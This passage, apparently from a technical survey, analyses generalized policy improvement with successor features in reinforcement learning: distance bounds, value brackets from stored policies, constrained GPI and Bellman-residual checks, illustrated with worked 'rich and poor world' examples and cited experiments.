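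The largest reward difference is δ, so the reward form of the bound allows a loss of up to 2δ/(1 − γ). GPI scores the hallway as if the agent will follow the old policy from there and enter X one step late. Entering X at once therefore scores slightly higher, so the agent does that and earns almost nothing from then on. The best policy goes through the hallway to Y and earns 2γδ/(1 − γ). As the reward in X approaches 0, the loss approaches that amount, which is 99 percent of the bound when γ = 0.99.

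The distance version of the bound can be just as close to the actual loss, given suitable features. If X has features (0.1, −1), Y has features (0.1, 1), and the task vector changes from (10, 0) to (10, 0.999), then with γ = 0.99 the bound is 200.8 and the actual loss is 197.8. The task vector changes by only about a tenth of its length, yet the agent earns 0.1 when it could have earned 197.9.

Any bound that depends only on the reward difference and the discount must hold in this environment, so the distance bound can't be lowered by more than a factor of γ. Nemecek and Parr (2021) similarly conclude in *Policy Caches with Successor Features* that the bound is close to the best possible when only the reward functions are known.

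A monitor needs a figure close to the true gap in the environment where the agent is working. Nemecek and Parr found the distance bound "quite loose" by this measure. Their grid contains twelve objects and a goal. Each new task gives a reward of 1 for the goal and divides a reward of 2 equally among two to five of the objects, so no return can exceed 3. With one feature for each object and one for the goal, the closest two of the 1,573 possible tasks are 0.447 apart. The distance bound for that pair is 0.894/(1 − γ), which is above 3 for any discount factor over about 0.7. Nemecek and Parr also computed an upper limit from stored values. It was lower than the upper limit from the distance bound, and the difference was much larger than the remaining uncertainty about the optimal value.

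As with the residual bound, much of this looseness comes from assuming that the largest difference occurs at every step, although an agent in the grid can pick up each object only once.

Cauchy–Schwarz can cause as much trouble. In one of their original experiments, Barreto and colleagues trained a simulated two-jointed arm to reach four of 12 targets and tested it on the other eight. The features were the negative distances to the 12 targets, and each task vector had a 1 for its own target and 0 elsewhere. Any two such vectors are √2 apart, whether the targets are neighbours or at opposite ends of the arm's reach. The new vector has length 1, and the bound exceeds the whole range of possible returns when the distance is greater than that length, as the next calculation shows. An alarm based on the bound would therefore have gone off for all eight test targets, even though the arm's performance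 on them improved as it trained on the other four.

The reward form works better in this case because the rewards for two targets differ by no more than the distance between the targets, so neighbouring targets have a small δ. Barreto and colleagues ask how to choose features so that nearby task vectors lead to similar policies. The theorem holds for any features, but how useful the distance is depends entirely on which features are chosen.

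### How many policies a useful guarantee would need

The reward on any transition lies between −φmax‖w‖ and φmax‖w‖, so all returns lie within a range of width 2φmax‖w‖/(1 − γ). Dividing the distance bound, without ε, by this width cancels φmax and the discount factor. The result is ‖w − wⱼ‖/‖w‖, the distance relative to the length of the new task vector.

Once the distance reaches ‖w‖, the bound covers the entire range. An agent that has learned nothing has the same guarantee, because every policy is optimal for the task vector 0, which gives no reward anywhere, and 0 is ‖w‖ from w. The rich and poor worlds are at this point, since the new task has length 0.71 and its nearest library task is 0.71 away. If rewards cannot be negative, the range is half as wide, so the bound covers it at a distance of ‖w‖/2.

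The bound guarantees a loss of at most 10 percent of φmax‖w‖/(1 − γ), the highest return that the lengths of the vectors allow, only if 2‖w − wⱼ‖ is at most 0.1‖w‖. The library therefore needs a task within 0.05‖w‖ of the new one.

Barreto and colleagues suggest covering the space of tasks with balls centred on library tasks, which would give a guarantee for every task in the space. The number of balls grows quickly with the number of features. With d features, a ball of radius 0.05 has 0.05^d times the volume of a ball of radius 1, so covering the larger ball takes at least 20^d smaller ones. That means at least 400 policies for two features, 160,000 for the four kinds of object in the 2018 experiments, and about 10 trillion for ten features.

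The library can be smaller if the agent measures the distance to the nearest positive multiple of wⱼ, because a policy that is optimal for wⱼ is also optimal for all of these multiples. In the rich and poor worlds, (0.5, 0) is closer to the new task than (1, 0) is, so the bounds fall to 11.3 and 10, which are still more than the agent could earn. For a 10 percent guarantee, every direction must now have a library policy within about 2.9 degrees. This takes at least 63 policies for two features and about 38,000 for four.

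Real libraries are much sparser. In the other original experiment by Barreto and colleagues, an agent moved through four rooms that held 12 objects of three classes. It faced 250 tasks in turn, and the reward for each class was drawn at random between −1 and 1 for each task. Even with all 250 policies stored, a new random task would typically lie about 0.18 from the nearest task in the library. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.95, that distance gives a bound of about 7. This is more than an agent could earn on an average task, since collecting every good object, avoiding every bad one and reaching the goal would earn at most 4, even without discounting. Still, the agent that built this library, which also kept learning on each task, more than doubled the average return of an earlier method for reusing policies.

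Barreto and colleagues also propose a more modest use of the distance. An agent with limited memory could store a new policy only when the new task is farther than some threshold from all the stored ones, or replace the nearest policy when memory is full. Distance need only be a rough guide to which policies are redundant for this to work. It could still fail in the example of the X and Y loops, where a rule that skipped every task within a tenth of its length would skip the policy the agent needed.

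### Rewards that are not weighted sums of features

Some rewards depend on combinations of features. If an agent earns a reward for orange boxes but nothing for blue boxes or for triangles of either colour, no set of separate weights for colours and shapes reproduces the reward. *Successor Feature Representations* (Reinke and Alameda-Pineda, 2021) extends GPI to such cases. For each state and action, the agent learns the discounted probability of encountering each possible feature vector in the future. It calculates the value of an old policy by multiplying each probability by the new reward for that feature vector and adding the results, so the reward can be any function R of the features.

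Their theorem has the same form as the earlier ones:

gap ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · (minᵢ D(R, Rᵢ) + ε).

Rᵢ is the reward function of library task i, and D(R, Rᵢ) is the expected absolute difference between R and Rᵢ on a transition, maximized over states and actions. The residual term disappears because the method does not fit any weights. The proof applies the reward form and then moves the absolute value inside the expectation, which can only raise the bound. For example, if an action's reward in the new task is equally likely to be 1 higher or 1 lower than in the library task, its expected reward is the same in both tasks, but D is at least 1.

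Avoiding the fit can help much more when a weighted sum reproduces the rewards poorly. In a version of the four-room environment with coloured shapes, Reinke and Alameda-Pineda gave each combination of colour and shape its own random reward and trained agents on 300 tasks in turn. Ordinary successor features did about as well as the new method when a weighted sum could nearly reproduce the rewards, with a mean error of 0.125. When the mean error was 1.625, they collected less than half as much reward as the new method. In a driving task that rewarded preferred distances from three markers, ordinary successor features did worse than an agent that learned every task from scratch.

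The method can require the agent to store a lot. With a limited number of feature vectors, it is equivalent to ordinary successor features with one indicator for each possible vector. The agent has to sort continuous features into bins, and the number of combinations of bins grows exponentially with the number of features. The driving agent avoided this growth only because its reward was a sum of three separate functions, one for each marker.

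The theorem's definition of ε also has a flaw that matters for a warning. It measures errors in the stored probabilities by their effect on the old task's reward, but GPI uses those probabilities with the new reward. Suppose the old task gave a reward of 1 for each red or blue object, and the agent overestimates the discounted number of red objects by 3 and underestimates the blue by 3. The errors cancel on the old task, so ε is 0. On a new task that rewards only red objects, at 1 each, the value is wrong by 3. The paper's convergence theorem permits such errors because it guarantees the learned function only up to differences that do not affect the reward during training. An agent should measure ε on the new reward, as the original distance bound requires, which is much harder before it has any experience of the task.

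### When the dynamics change as well

All of these bounds assume that the environment still responds to actions as it did in training. A worn wheel or a wet floor can violate this assumption even if the robot's task vector matches one in the library. The distance is then zero, and the bound is also zero if the agent uses its old estimate of ε.

*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) lets both the rewards and the dynamics vary. Like the reward, the probability of each transition is a weighted sum of fixed features, with the dynamics weights in a vector p. Each library entry has a reward vector wⱼ and a dynamics vector pⱼ. For every state and action, the agent stores a matrix τ in place of the usual successor features. It scores an old policy in the new environment by multiplying τ by p on one side and w on the other.

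The score is exact only for the first transition, because the agent applies the new dynamics to its next step, but τ describes what happens afterwards under the old dynamics.

The bound uses a number κⱼ that limits how far apart the new and old dynamics can be. For any state and action, add up the absolute differences between the new and old probabilities of every next state. The total is at most κⱼ, which is either 2, the largest total possible, or a constant multiplied by ‖p − pⱼ‖, whichever is smaller. The theorem is then

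gap ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · [ φmax · minⱼ( ‖w − wⱼ‖ + κⱼ‖wⱼ‖/(1 − γ) ) + γφmax‖w‖ · maxⱼ κⱼ/(1 − γ)² + ‖w‖ρ ].

| Term inside the square brackets | Source of the possible loss |
|---|---|
| φmax‖w − wⱼ‖ | The library task rewards different things |
| φmax κⱼ‖wⱼ‖/(1 − γ) | The library policy is optimal for different dynamics |
| γφmax‖w‖ · maxⱼ κⱼ/(1 − γ)² | The scores use old dynamics after the first step |
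| ‖w‖ρ | The agent has learned τ inexactly, with a largest error of ρ |

If all the dynamics match, every κⱼ is zero and the ordinary distance bound remains, with ‖w‖ρ in place of ε.

The minimum covers the first two terms together, so one library task that is close in both rewards and dynamics is enough to keep them small. The term with the maximum is small only if every library task has dynamics similar to the new task's, because GPI acts on the highest score and any entry can supply it. Suppose a delivery robot has nine policies learned on wet floors and one learned on a dry floor. When the floor is wet, the dry-floor entry's score for a fast route around a corner may exceed the nine accurate scores, because it is calculated as if the floor had good grip from the second step onwards.

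As a result, adding a policy to the library can make this bound worse, whereas the ordinary distance bound with exact values never rises when the library grows. Here, one policy from a very different environment raises the maximum for every task. An agent could leave such policies out when it applies GPI, and the theorem would then hold for the smaller library.

The dynamics term is also extremely large. With γ = 0.9, it allows a loss of 1,800 × κ × φmax‖w‖, while returns span only 20 × φmax‖w‖, so the bound becomes uninformative when the largest κ exceeds 0.011. With γ = 0.99, that threshold is about 0.0001.

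The paper's test environment shows how small these numbers are. It is a grid of three rows and four columns with one blocked cell, an exit with a reward of 1, an exit with a reward of −1 and a small penalty for each step. Each move goes in the intended direction with some probability and otherwise slips to either side. Changing the probability of an intended move from 0.80 to 0.81 changes the next-state probabilities by a total of 0.02. At γ = 0.9, this change is enough to make the bound wider than the range of returns.

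Nikulski and colleagues trained their agent in four versions of the grid, each combining an intended-move probability of 0.65 or 0.95 with a step reward of −0.02 or −0.2. If the library consists of these four, any test environment with parameters between theirs differs from at least one entry by a total of 0.3 or more, so the bound would be useless across the whole range, including in the training environments.

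The agent nevertheless did well. The test covered 620 combinations of move probability and step reward, and the agents received the true reward and dynamics vectors. The best behaviour varies considerably across this range. The shortest route past the bad exit is best when moves are reliable, but a longer, safer route is better when slips are frequent. The comparison included USFA, a standard method that learns successor features for many policies in one network but does not represent the dynamics. It also included two restricted versions of the new method, each trained on only one kind of variation.

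| Method | Variation in training | Mean error in action-values | States with the optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust successor features | Rewards and dynamics | 0.063 | 93.6% |
| USFA | Rewards and dynamics | 0.131 | 86.7% |
| Restricted version | Rewards only | 0.186 | 86.8% |
| Restricted version | Dynamics only | 0.263 | 91.3% |

USFA was trained in the same environments as the full method but had twice the error. Its errors were smallest at move probabilities slightly below 0.8, close to the average of its two training values, as if it had learned a single compromise between them. In another test, the agents had to estimate the reward and dynamics vectors from their first steps. The full method adapted in every new environment, while the others adapted only in some.

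The version trained only on dynamics had the largest value errors but came second in choosing the right action. An agent picks the action with the highest value, so an error that shifts all the values in a state by the same amount doesn't change its choice. This version always trained with a step reward of −0.1, and it may have misjudged the total reward of a long route while still recognizing which route was shorter. Small errors can do more harm if they reverse the order of two actions with nearly equal values.

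The share of correct actions doesn't measure loss either, because it counts every state equally, whether the wrong action barely reduces the return or sends the agent into the bad exit. The bounds use value errors, so under them the dynamics-only version would count as the least reliable of the four, although it chose correctly more often than two of the others.

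## Bracketing the optimal value with stored value functions

The distance bound uses the library's task vectors but not its stored optimal values. The optimal value for each library task is the most any policy could earn on that task, and together these values give an upper bound on what any policy could earn on a new task. The best stored policy's value on the new task gives a lower bound, because the optimal policy must do at least as well, so the new task's optimal value lies between the two bounds.

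### Why old optimal values limit new ones

Suppose the new task vector is a non-negative combination of library task vectors, w = α₁w₁ + … + αₙwₙ, with every αᵢ ≥ 0. A policy's value on any task is its successor features multiplied by the task vector. Its value on the new task is therefore the same combination of its values on the library tasks:

V^π_w(s) = Σ αᵢ V^π_i(s).

On library task i, no policy can earn more than the optimal value Vᵢ*(s). Since no αᵢ is negative, the sum is at most Σ αᵢVᵢ*(s). This holds for every policy, including the best one for the new task, so

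V*_w(s) ≤ Σ αᵢVᵢ*(s).

The inequality also has a geometric interpretation. The graph of one policy's value against the task vector is a straight line, or a flat surface when there are several features. The optimal value at each point is the height of the highest line there. A maximum of straight lines is convex, so between any two of its points it never rises above the chord joining them. A chord between optimal values in the library is therefore an upper bound, and the lines of the stored policies are lower bounds.

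In the rich and poor worlds, both library tasks have an optimal value of 10 at the start state. The optimal value of any new task (x, 1 − x) there is therefore at most 10x + 10(1 − x) = 10 and at least the larger of 10x and 10(1 − x).

| New task | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Optimal value, rich world | 9 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Optimal value, poor world | 9 | 7 | 5 |
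| Lower limit | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Certified gap | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Distance bound, rich world | 3.2 | 9.6 | 16.0 |

The certified gap is the upper limit minus the lower limit. GPI does at least as well as the best stored policy, so its suboptimality gap can't exceed the certified gap. In these examples the certified gap is less than a third of the distance bound, although both grow as the new task gets farther from the tasks in the library.

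### Nemecek and Parr's theorem and rule

Nemecek and Parr proved the result in a form that allows for errors in learned values. With Ṽ for a learned value and ε(s) for the size of its error in state s,

maxᵢ [Ṽ^{πᵢ}_w(s) − ε^{πᵢ}_w(s)] ≤ V*_w(s) ≤ Σ αᵢ [Ṽᵢ(s) + εᵢ(s)].

The left side uses each policy's value on the new task, and the right side uses its value on the task it was trained for. Neither side has the distance bound's factor of 1/(1 − γ), because the stored values already include what really happens at later steps.

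The errors on the right concern the library's own tasks, so the agent can estimate them in advance. Nemecek and Parr suggest running each policy once on its own task and comparing the results with the stored successor features. In their experiments, they assumed that errors were small and left them out when deciding whether a library was good enough.

The upper limit also requires the library policies to be optimal for their own tasks. Suppose training stopped when each policy in the rich world earned 6 on its own task instead of 10. The upper limit for (0.5, 0.5) would then be 6, although 7.2 is attainable. An undertrained library can therefore make the bracket look safer than it is. The error terms would not reveal the problem, because the stored values could be exact for these policies.

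A library with more tasks than features usually offers several ways to build the new task vector, and each gives a valid upper limit. The agent finds the smallest by solving a linear program:

minimize Σ αᵢVᵢ(s), subject to Σ αᵢwᵢ = w and αᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

The program has one variable for each stored policy and one equation for each reward feature. Standard software solves such problems quickly, and the agent needs no experience of the new task. If no non-negative combination produces w, the program has no solution and the agent gets no upper limit.

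With the optimal policy for (0.6, 0.4) added to the library, the best combination for (0.5, 0.5) gives (0.6, 0.4) a weight of 5/6 and (0, 1) a weight of 1/6. In the rich world, the added policy takes the detour to the third loop and earns 7.2. The upper limit falls from 10 to 5/6 × 7.2 + 1/6 × 10 = 7.67, and the lower limit rises from 5 to 7.2.

In the poor world, the added policy enters the A loop, as one of the stored policies already does, so the agent gains no new behavior and the lower limit stays at 5. The upper limit still falls, to 5/6 × 6 + 1/6 × 10 = 6.67, because we now know that no policy earns more than 6 on (0.6, 0.4).

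Nemecek and Parr turned the bracket into a rule for managing a library. When a new task arrives, the agent computes both limits at the start state and learns a new policy if

(upper − lower)/|lower| > η,

where η is a threshold chosen in advance. If the start state varies, the agent can average the gap over the likely ones. They wanted to avoid unnecessary training, but the same test can raise an alarm, and it is the closest thing to a runtime warning in the published work on GPI.

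When the lower limit is positive and the ratio is at most η, the agent is guaranteed at least 1/(1 + η) of the optimal value, or about 91 percent for η = 0.1. However, the ratio changes if a constant is added to every reward. Adding 1 to every reward in the two worlds raises every value by 10, so the bracket for (0.5, 0.5) moves from 5–10 to 15–20. The ratio falls from 1 to 0.33, although every policy falls short of the optimal value by the same amount as before.

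### The bracket in the rich and poor worlds

With the original two policies, the bracket for (0.5, 0.5) is 5 to 10 in both worlds and the ratio is 1. Any threshold below 1 gives a correct alarm in the rich world and a false one in the poor world. The bracket is much narrower than the distance bound, but at the start state it still can't distinguish the two worlds.

A second form of the linear program shows why. Alegre and colleagues, who use the size of the gap to choose training tasks, proved that the program gives the same result as maximizing ψ·w over all vectors ψ that satisfy ψ·wᵢ ≤ Vᵢ* for every library task. This finds the best successor features that the stored values don't rule out. Here the maximizing ψ is (10, 10), which would require collecting the full reward for both features at once.

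This isn't possible in either world. But if another action led straight from the start to a loop with features (1, 1), the optimal values of the two library tasks would still be 10, and the new task's would also be 10. So no calculation that uses only the two library values can give an upper limit below 10.

The agent therefore needs more information about what is possible in the environment. *Successor Feature Sets* (2021) describes a representation that covers the successor features of all policies, including untrained ones. In the rich world it would include (7.2, 7.2), for the detour to the third loop, and the upper limit would equal the true optimum in both worlds. However, the exact calculation can be intractable, and the paper's experiments used an approximation in fairly small environments with known dynamics.

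A simpler addition is an upper bound on the return, since no policy can earn more than the largest reward at every step. This gives V*_w(s) ≤ max(φ·w)/(1 − γ), where the maximum is over all transitions. The largest reward on the new task is 0.8 in the rich world and 0.5 in the poor one, so the upper bounds are 8 and 5.

| | Rich world | Poor world |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket from stored values | 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 |
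| Bracket with the ceiling | 5 to 8 | 5 to 5 |
| Optimal value | 7.2 | 5 |

The false alarm in the poor world disappears, because the bracket now proves that the agent's policy is optimal there. The rich world still sets off an alarm for any η below 0.6, and its certified gap of 3 is not far above the true gap of 2.2.

The ceiling has a precedent in work on dividing a large problem into regions, such as the rooms of a building. Parr (1998), in *Flexible Decomposition Algorithms for Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Problems*, stored several policies for each room and asked whether they would suffice once the room was connected to the rest. The values of the states just outside the exits play the same role as the task vector, since a policy's value inside the room is a linear function of them. His linear program uses the stored policies to compute an upper bound on the optimal value, and it includes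 a maximum that no state's value can exceed. When the exit values lie outside the range that the stored policies cover, the program returns this maximum, so the bound is always finite. A ceiling would likewise give a finite upper bound for a task vector that no non-negative combination can produce.

The ceiling worked well in the poor world because that world's largest reward repeats forever. Suppose instead that entering the third loop gave (0.8, 0.8) once, followed by (0.3, 0.3) at every later step. The detour would be worth 0.9 × (0.8 + 2.7) = 3.15, so the agent would still be right to skip it. But the largest reward would now be 0.8, which would raise the ceiling back to 8 and bring back the false alarm. The agent also needs to know the largest reward on any transition, which, like φmax, is hard to find with learned features.

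An agent could recompute the bracket in every state it visits, but this would help only before an irreversible choice. Once the agent has entered the A loop, the optimal values of the two library tasks are 10 and 0, so the upper limit for the new task is 5. The lower limit is also 5, so the certified gap is zero. In the rich world, the warning therefore stops as soon as the agent makes its mistake, because the agent can do no better from its new state. A monitor would have to record the gap at the start or check each action before the agent takes it.

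### How the rule performed in experiments

Nemecek and Parr tested the rule in three simulated environments. In each, they started with a library for a set of base tasks, presented combinations of those tasks one at a time, and averaged the results over 5,000 or 10,000 random orders. They had trained policies for all the tasks beforehand, so they could replay the same sequence of decisions with different thresholds.

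| Environment | Base tasks | New tasks | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 12 | 1,573 | With η = 0.1, about two thirds of new policies were unnecessary |
| Terrainworld | 7 | 128 | With η = 0.01, the library was about a third smaller |
| Reacher | 12 | 286 | The lower limit hardly depended on η, but the upper limit did |

The comparison with the distance bound used Gridworld, a grid with twelve objects and a goal. The grid has four sections in a row, each with three parallel paths and an object on each path. A base task gives a reward of 2 for one object and 1 for the goal, so no base task can have an optimal value above 3. The weights of every combination add up to 1, so the upper limit from stored values can't exceed 3 either. This is why it was so much lower than the limit from the distance bound. The comparison even favoured the distance bound, which could use the task vectors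 of all earlier tasks, while the bracket used only the policies stored with η = 0.1.

The bracket is still loose for some of these tasks. For example, suppose two objects lie on parallel paths in the same section, and each is worth 1 on the new task. An agent that passes through the section once can collect only one of them, so it earns 2 before discounting, including 1 for the goal. The upper limit before discounting is 3, because each object was easy to collect in its own base task and the stored values don't reflect the conflict. The ceiling doesn't tighten the bracket here, because the largest single reward is 1 and 1/(1 − γ) is above 3 for any discount factor over about 0.67.

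In Gridworld, the upper limit changed mostly at thresholds below 0.2, and the lower limit mostly at thresholds above 0.2. Nemecek and Parr explain that the lower limit depends on whether the library has enough different behaviours, while the upper limit depends on how densely its tasks cover the space of task vectors. For example, the policy for (0.6, 0.4) in the poor world lowered the upper limit without adding a new behaviour.

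In Terrainworld, every cell of a grid contains one or more of seven terrain types. Each base task penalizes one type, and each new task combines the seven penalties with coefficients of 1 or 30, which could represent a vehicle that handles some surfaces well and others badly. As the library grew, the bracket narrowed much faster than in Gridworld, probably because many of the 128 tasks have nearly the same best route. Requiring only a guarantee within 1 percent made a third of the policies redundant.

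The Reacher results are less encouraging for an alarm. A simulated two-joint arm had to tap targets, with two or three of the twelve active in each new task, and a neural network estimated the successor features. The best policy from the base tasks was already close to optimal on the new tasks, so storing more policies barely raised the lower limit. But the upper limit stayed well above the optimum when the library was small, so an alarm would often have gone off over small losses. Nemecek and Parr note that the small true gap is visible only in hindsight, because an agent can't tell where between the two limits the optimum lies.

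These experiments measured the width of the bracket and the size of the library. They did not measure how often a wide bracket coincided with a large loss, which would help in judging whether bracket width is useful as a warning.

### When the lower limit is too low

The lower limit of the bracket can also be too low, because the agent computes it by assuming that it will follow one stored policy from its first action onwards, while GPI can switch between policies. In an extreme example from Alegre and colleagues, a submarine collects treasure in a 10 × 11 grid and is penalized for time. With only three stored policies, GPI recovered every policy that is optimal for some weighting of treasure and time. On tasks for which none of the three stored policies is optimal, the lower limit is below the optimal value, so the certified gap is positive even though GPI acts optimally.

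The agent can get a more precise warning by computing a bracket for each action, with stored action-values in place of state values. At the start of both worlds, the brackets for the task (0.5, 0.5) are:

| Action | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 4.5 | 9 |

The value of A is certain because the agent can't leave the A loop. The value of B is also certain, and only the value of C is in doubt. The largest upper limit is 9, which also gives a slightly narrower bracket for the state as a whole with almost no extra computation. But this calculation depends on stored values for an action that neither library policy takes at the start, and those values may be less accurate.

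Singh and Cohn (1997), in *How to Dynamically Merge Markov Decision Processes*, used such brackets to eliminate actions. Their agent does several jobs at once, and its reward is the sum of the jobs' rewards. The sum of the best values for the separate jobs is an upper limit, since doing the jobs together can only restrict the agent's choices. The largest of those values is a lower limit if no reward is negative. The agent can permanently discard any action whose upper limit is below another action's lower limit. With a model of the environment, it can narrow the brackets step by step until only one action remains in each state.

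The test used a 5 × 5 grid in which the agent had to find food while avoiding a predator. Starting from solutions to the two separate tasks, the method found the optimal policy with a fifth to a quarter of the updates needed to solve the problem from scratch. An agent that acted greedily on the initial values did well below the optimum, so the initial bracket needed refining before it could guide actions well.

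### Tasks with negative weights

The upper limit fails if some αᵢ is negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. Kim, Park and Kim (2022), in *Constrained GPI for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the theorem to these tasks. A negative weight rewards the agent for earning little on the library task. To limit how much it can gain this way, the agent needs a floor Cᵢ, a value that no policy on task i can fall below. With exact values, their upper limit is

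Q*_w(s, a) ≤ Σ αᵢQᵢ*(s, a) over tasks with αᵢ ≥ 0 + Σ αᵢCᵢ over tasks with αᵢ < 0.

The lower limit is the same as before. A simple floor is the smallest reward on task i divided by 1 − γ. If the new task has several decompositions, the agent can again find the smallest upper limit with a linear program.

In either of the two worlds, the task (1, −1) equals the first library task minus the second. The optimal value of the first task is 10, and the second never gives a negative reward, so its value is at least 0. The optimal value of the new task is therefore at most 10 − 0 = 10. The stored policy for (1, 0) enters the A loop and never collects the penalized feature, so it also earns 10 on the new task. The lower and upper limits are both 10, which proves that this policy is optimal even though the task lies outside the range of Nemecek and Parr's theorem.

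The result is less precise when a library task can give negative rewards. Suppose the hallway in the poor world also led to a loop with features (0.8, −0.8). The floor for the second task would fall to −0.8/0.1 = −8, and the upper limit for (1, −1) would rise to 18. An alarm would be correct, because the new loop earns 1.6 per step on the task, or 14.4 from the start, and GPI would miss it and earn 10. But the limit would also rise to 18 if only one transition had these features and the agent could make it only once, and then the alarm would be false.

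The floor can be much too low in tasks where the agent meets each penalty only a few times. In the four-room environment of Barreto and colleagues, a library task might give a reward of −1 for one class of object. With their discount factor of 0.95, the simple floor is −20, which is the return from picking up a bad object at every step forever, but the environment has only 12 objects. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest learning the lowest attainable value in each state during training. This would require training a policy to do as badly as possible on each library task and estimating its value accurately.

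### Using the limits to correct estimates

Kim and colleagues used their bracket mainly to improve the agent's behaviour. They studied universal successor feature approximators (USFAs), networks that take a task vector as input and estimate the successor features of the optimal policy for that task. A USFA can estimate these features for a new task without training on it, but the estimate may be badly wrong if the task is unlike those in training.

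In constrained GPI, the agent lowers any estimated action-value above the bracket to the upper limit and raises any below it to the lower limit. It then takes the action with the highest corrected value. The network needs no further training. The correction would change nothing if the agent used only the stored library policies, because their values already lie within the bracket.

The first test was Scavenger, an 11 × 11 grid with 20 objects of two or four classes. When the agent picks up an object, a new one appears elsewhere. Each training task rewarded one class, and each test task gave every class a reward of 1 or −1. Every test task with a negative reward therefore needed the extended theorem. Kim and colleagues trained eight networks and used them to compare constrained GPI with ordinary GPI, which they ran with the policies for the library tasks, with the estimated policy for the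 new task, and with both. Constrained GPI scored higher. With four classes, it also matched or beat networks that had to respect the limits during the second half of their training.

They also recorded how often the limits mattered:

| Classes of object | Highest action-value raised to the lower limit | Highest action-value reduced to the upper limit | Chosen action changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.94% | 43.01% | 22.11% |
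| 4 | 5.60% | 46.86% | 20.78% |

In nearly half of the decisions, the network's highest estimate was above what any policy could earn according to the library's values. These violations could serve as a different kind of warning from a wide bracket, which shows only that the agent may be missing something. An estimate outside a valid bracket must be wrong, and counting violations requires no extra training or knowledge of the true optimum. However, Kim and colleagues left out the error terms when they applied the limits, so a violation could also come from errors in the library's own values.

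The frequencies also suggest that most corrections would not merit an alarm. The agent's choice changed in only about a fifth of decisions, because the top action often still has the highest value after its value is reduced. A monitor could report only the violations that change the action.

The second test used DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional environment with a first-person view. The agent had to reach an object in a room and received a reward of 1 if it succeeded in time. In one version, objects were in the left half of the room during training and in the right half during testing. In the other, they were near the centre during training and farther away during testing. Constrained GPI did better than all three forms of ordinary GPI in both versions, although every method did much worse when the objects were farther away than they had been in training.

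The agent in DeepMind Lab had to learn the reward features and task vectors along with the successor features. A weighted sum of two learned features may not reproduce the reward for reaching a distant object, so the bounds were only estimates. They were good enough to improve the agent's choices, but they could exclude the true optimal value, and a narrow gap between them would not prove that the agent was safe.

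### Where the argument no longer applies

Recent theoretical work, such as the bound of Nikulski and colleagues for changing dynamics, has tended to extend the distance bound instead of the bracket. The bracket doesn't apply directly to their setting, because an optimal value learned on a slippery floor doesn't bound the maximum reward a robot could get on a dry one.

The proof also requires a linear reward. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) points out that learning with successor features is equivalent to learning with several objectives when the user's utility is a weighted sum of them. With a non-linear utility, the best policy can depend on whether one applies the utility to each step's reward, to the total from each run or to the expected total. For example, if a user cares only about the smaller of two totals, a policy's value on the new task is not a weighted sum of its values on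 the library tasks, so the first step of the proof fails.

*Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games* (2025) extends the limit on GPI's loss to games in which two players take turns. In such games, however, the upper limit from stored optimal values can be wrong. Suppose the opponent chooses whether the agent receives features (1, 0) or (0, 1) to minimize the agent's reward. On the task (1, 0) the opponent chooses (0, 1), and on the task (0, 1) it chooses (1, 0), so the agent's optimal value is 0 on both. Combining these values gives an upper limit of 0 for the task (0.5, 0.5), but the agent receives 0.5 whichever features the opponent chooses.

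## Testing composed values by looking one step ahead

The stored values gave the same bracket, 5 to 10, at the start state of both the rich and poor worlds because the worlds differ only beyond the hallway. An agent that knows where its actions lead can look into the hallway before it acts. It recomputes an action's value from the immediate reward and its estimates for the next state, then compares the result with its original estimate.

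### The Bellman residual

Let Q be any estimate of the action-values on the new task, such as Q_max, the highest library value for each state and action. Looking one step ahead turns it into a new estimate,

TQ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and E averages over the possible next states. The Bellman residual is the difference TQ(s, a) − Q(s, a). Only the optimal values Q* have a residual of zero everywhere, so a residual that differs from zero anywhere proves that Q is wrong as an estimate of Q*. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026), which designs test problems with known solutions, points out that one can check the residual at a single state and action without solving the whole problem.

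### From the residual to a two-sided bound

Suppose the residual lies between m and M for every state and action, so that

Q + m ≤ TQ ≤ Q + M.

Now look ahead again from each part of this inequality. Higher estimates for the next state never give a lower result, so the order stays the same. Adding a constant to every estimate raises the result by γ times that constant, because the next state is one step away. Therefore

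TQ + γm ≤ T²Q ≤ TQ + γM.

A third look-ahead changes the estimate by between γ²m and γ²M, a fourth by between γ³m and γ³M, and so on. Repeated look-ahead converges to Q*. Adding up all the changes after the first gives

TQ + γm/(1 − γ) ≤ Q* ≤ TQ + γM/(1 − γ).

Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni (2023), in *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds*, proved this for objectives with an entropy bonus and proved a slightly different version for ordinary rewards. They emphasize that Q can be any bounded function, even one that doesn't come from a policy.

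This makes the test less dependent on accurate learning than the distance bound or the bracket, which both need a separate allowance for the value error ε, which the agent may not know. Here the limits apply directly to the learned values, because any error in them affects the residual. The same steps also show that an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated Q has a suboptimality gap of at most (M − m)/(1 − γ).

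If the library's values are exact, the residual of Q_max is never negative, because switching from a library policy to the best continuation available in the next state cannot lower that policy's value. The proof of the improvement guarantee uses the same argument. A negative residual is therefore a sign that some stored value is wrong, provided the agent is right about where the action leads. A positive residual can also come from a wrong value, but it can instead mean that the library is missing a better policy.

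### The residual in the two worlds

At the start of both worlds, Q_max is 5 for A, 5 for B and 4.5 for C. In the rich hallway, the best stored value is 8, for entering the third loop, so the looked-ahead value of C is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. In the poor hallway, the best stored value is 5, so the looked-ahead value of C stays at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The residual is zero for every other state and action in both worlds.

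| | Rich world | Poor world |
|---|---|---|
| Value of C in Q_max | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Value of C after one look-ahead | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Residual at C | 2.7 | 0 |
| Lower limit on the optimal value at the start | 7.2 | 5 |
| Upper limit on the optimal value at the start | 31.5 | 5 |
| Optimal value at the start | 7.2 | 5 |

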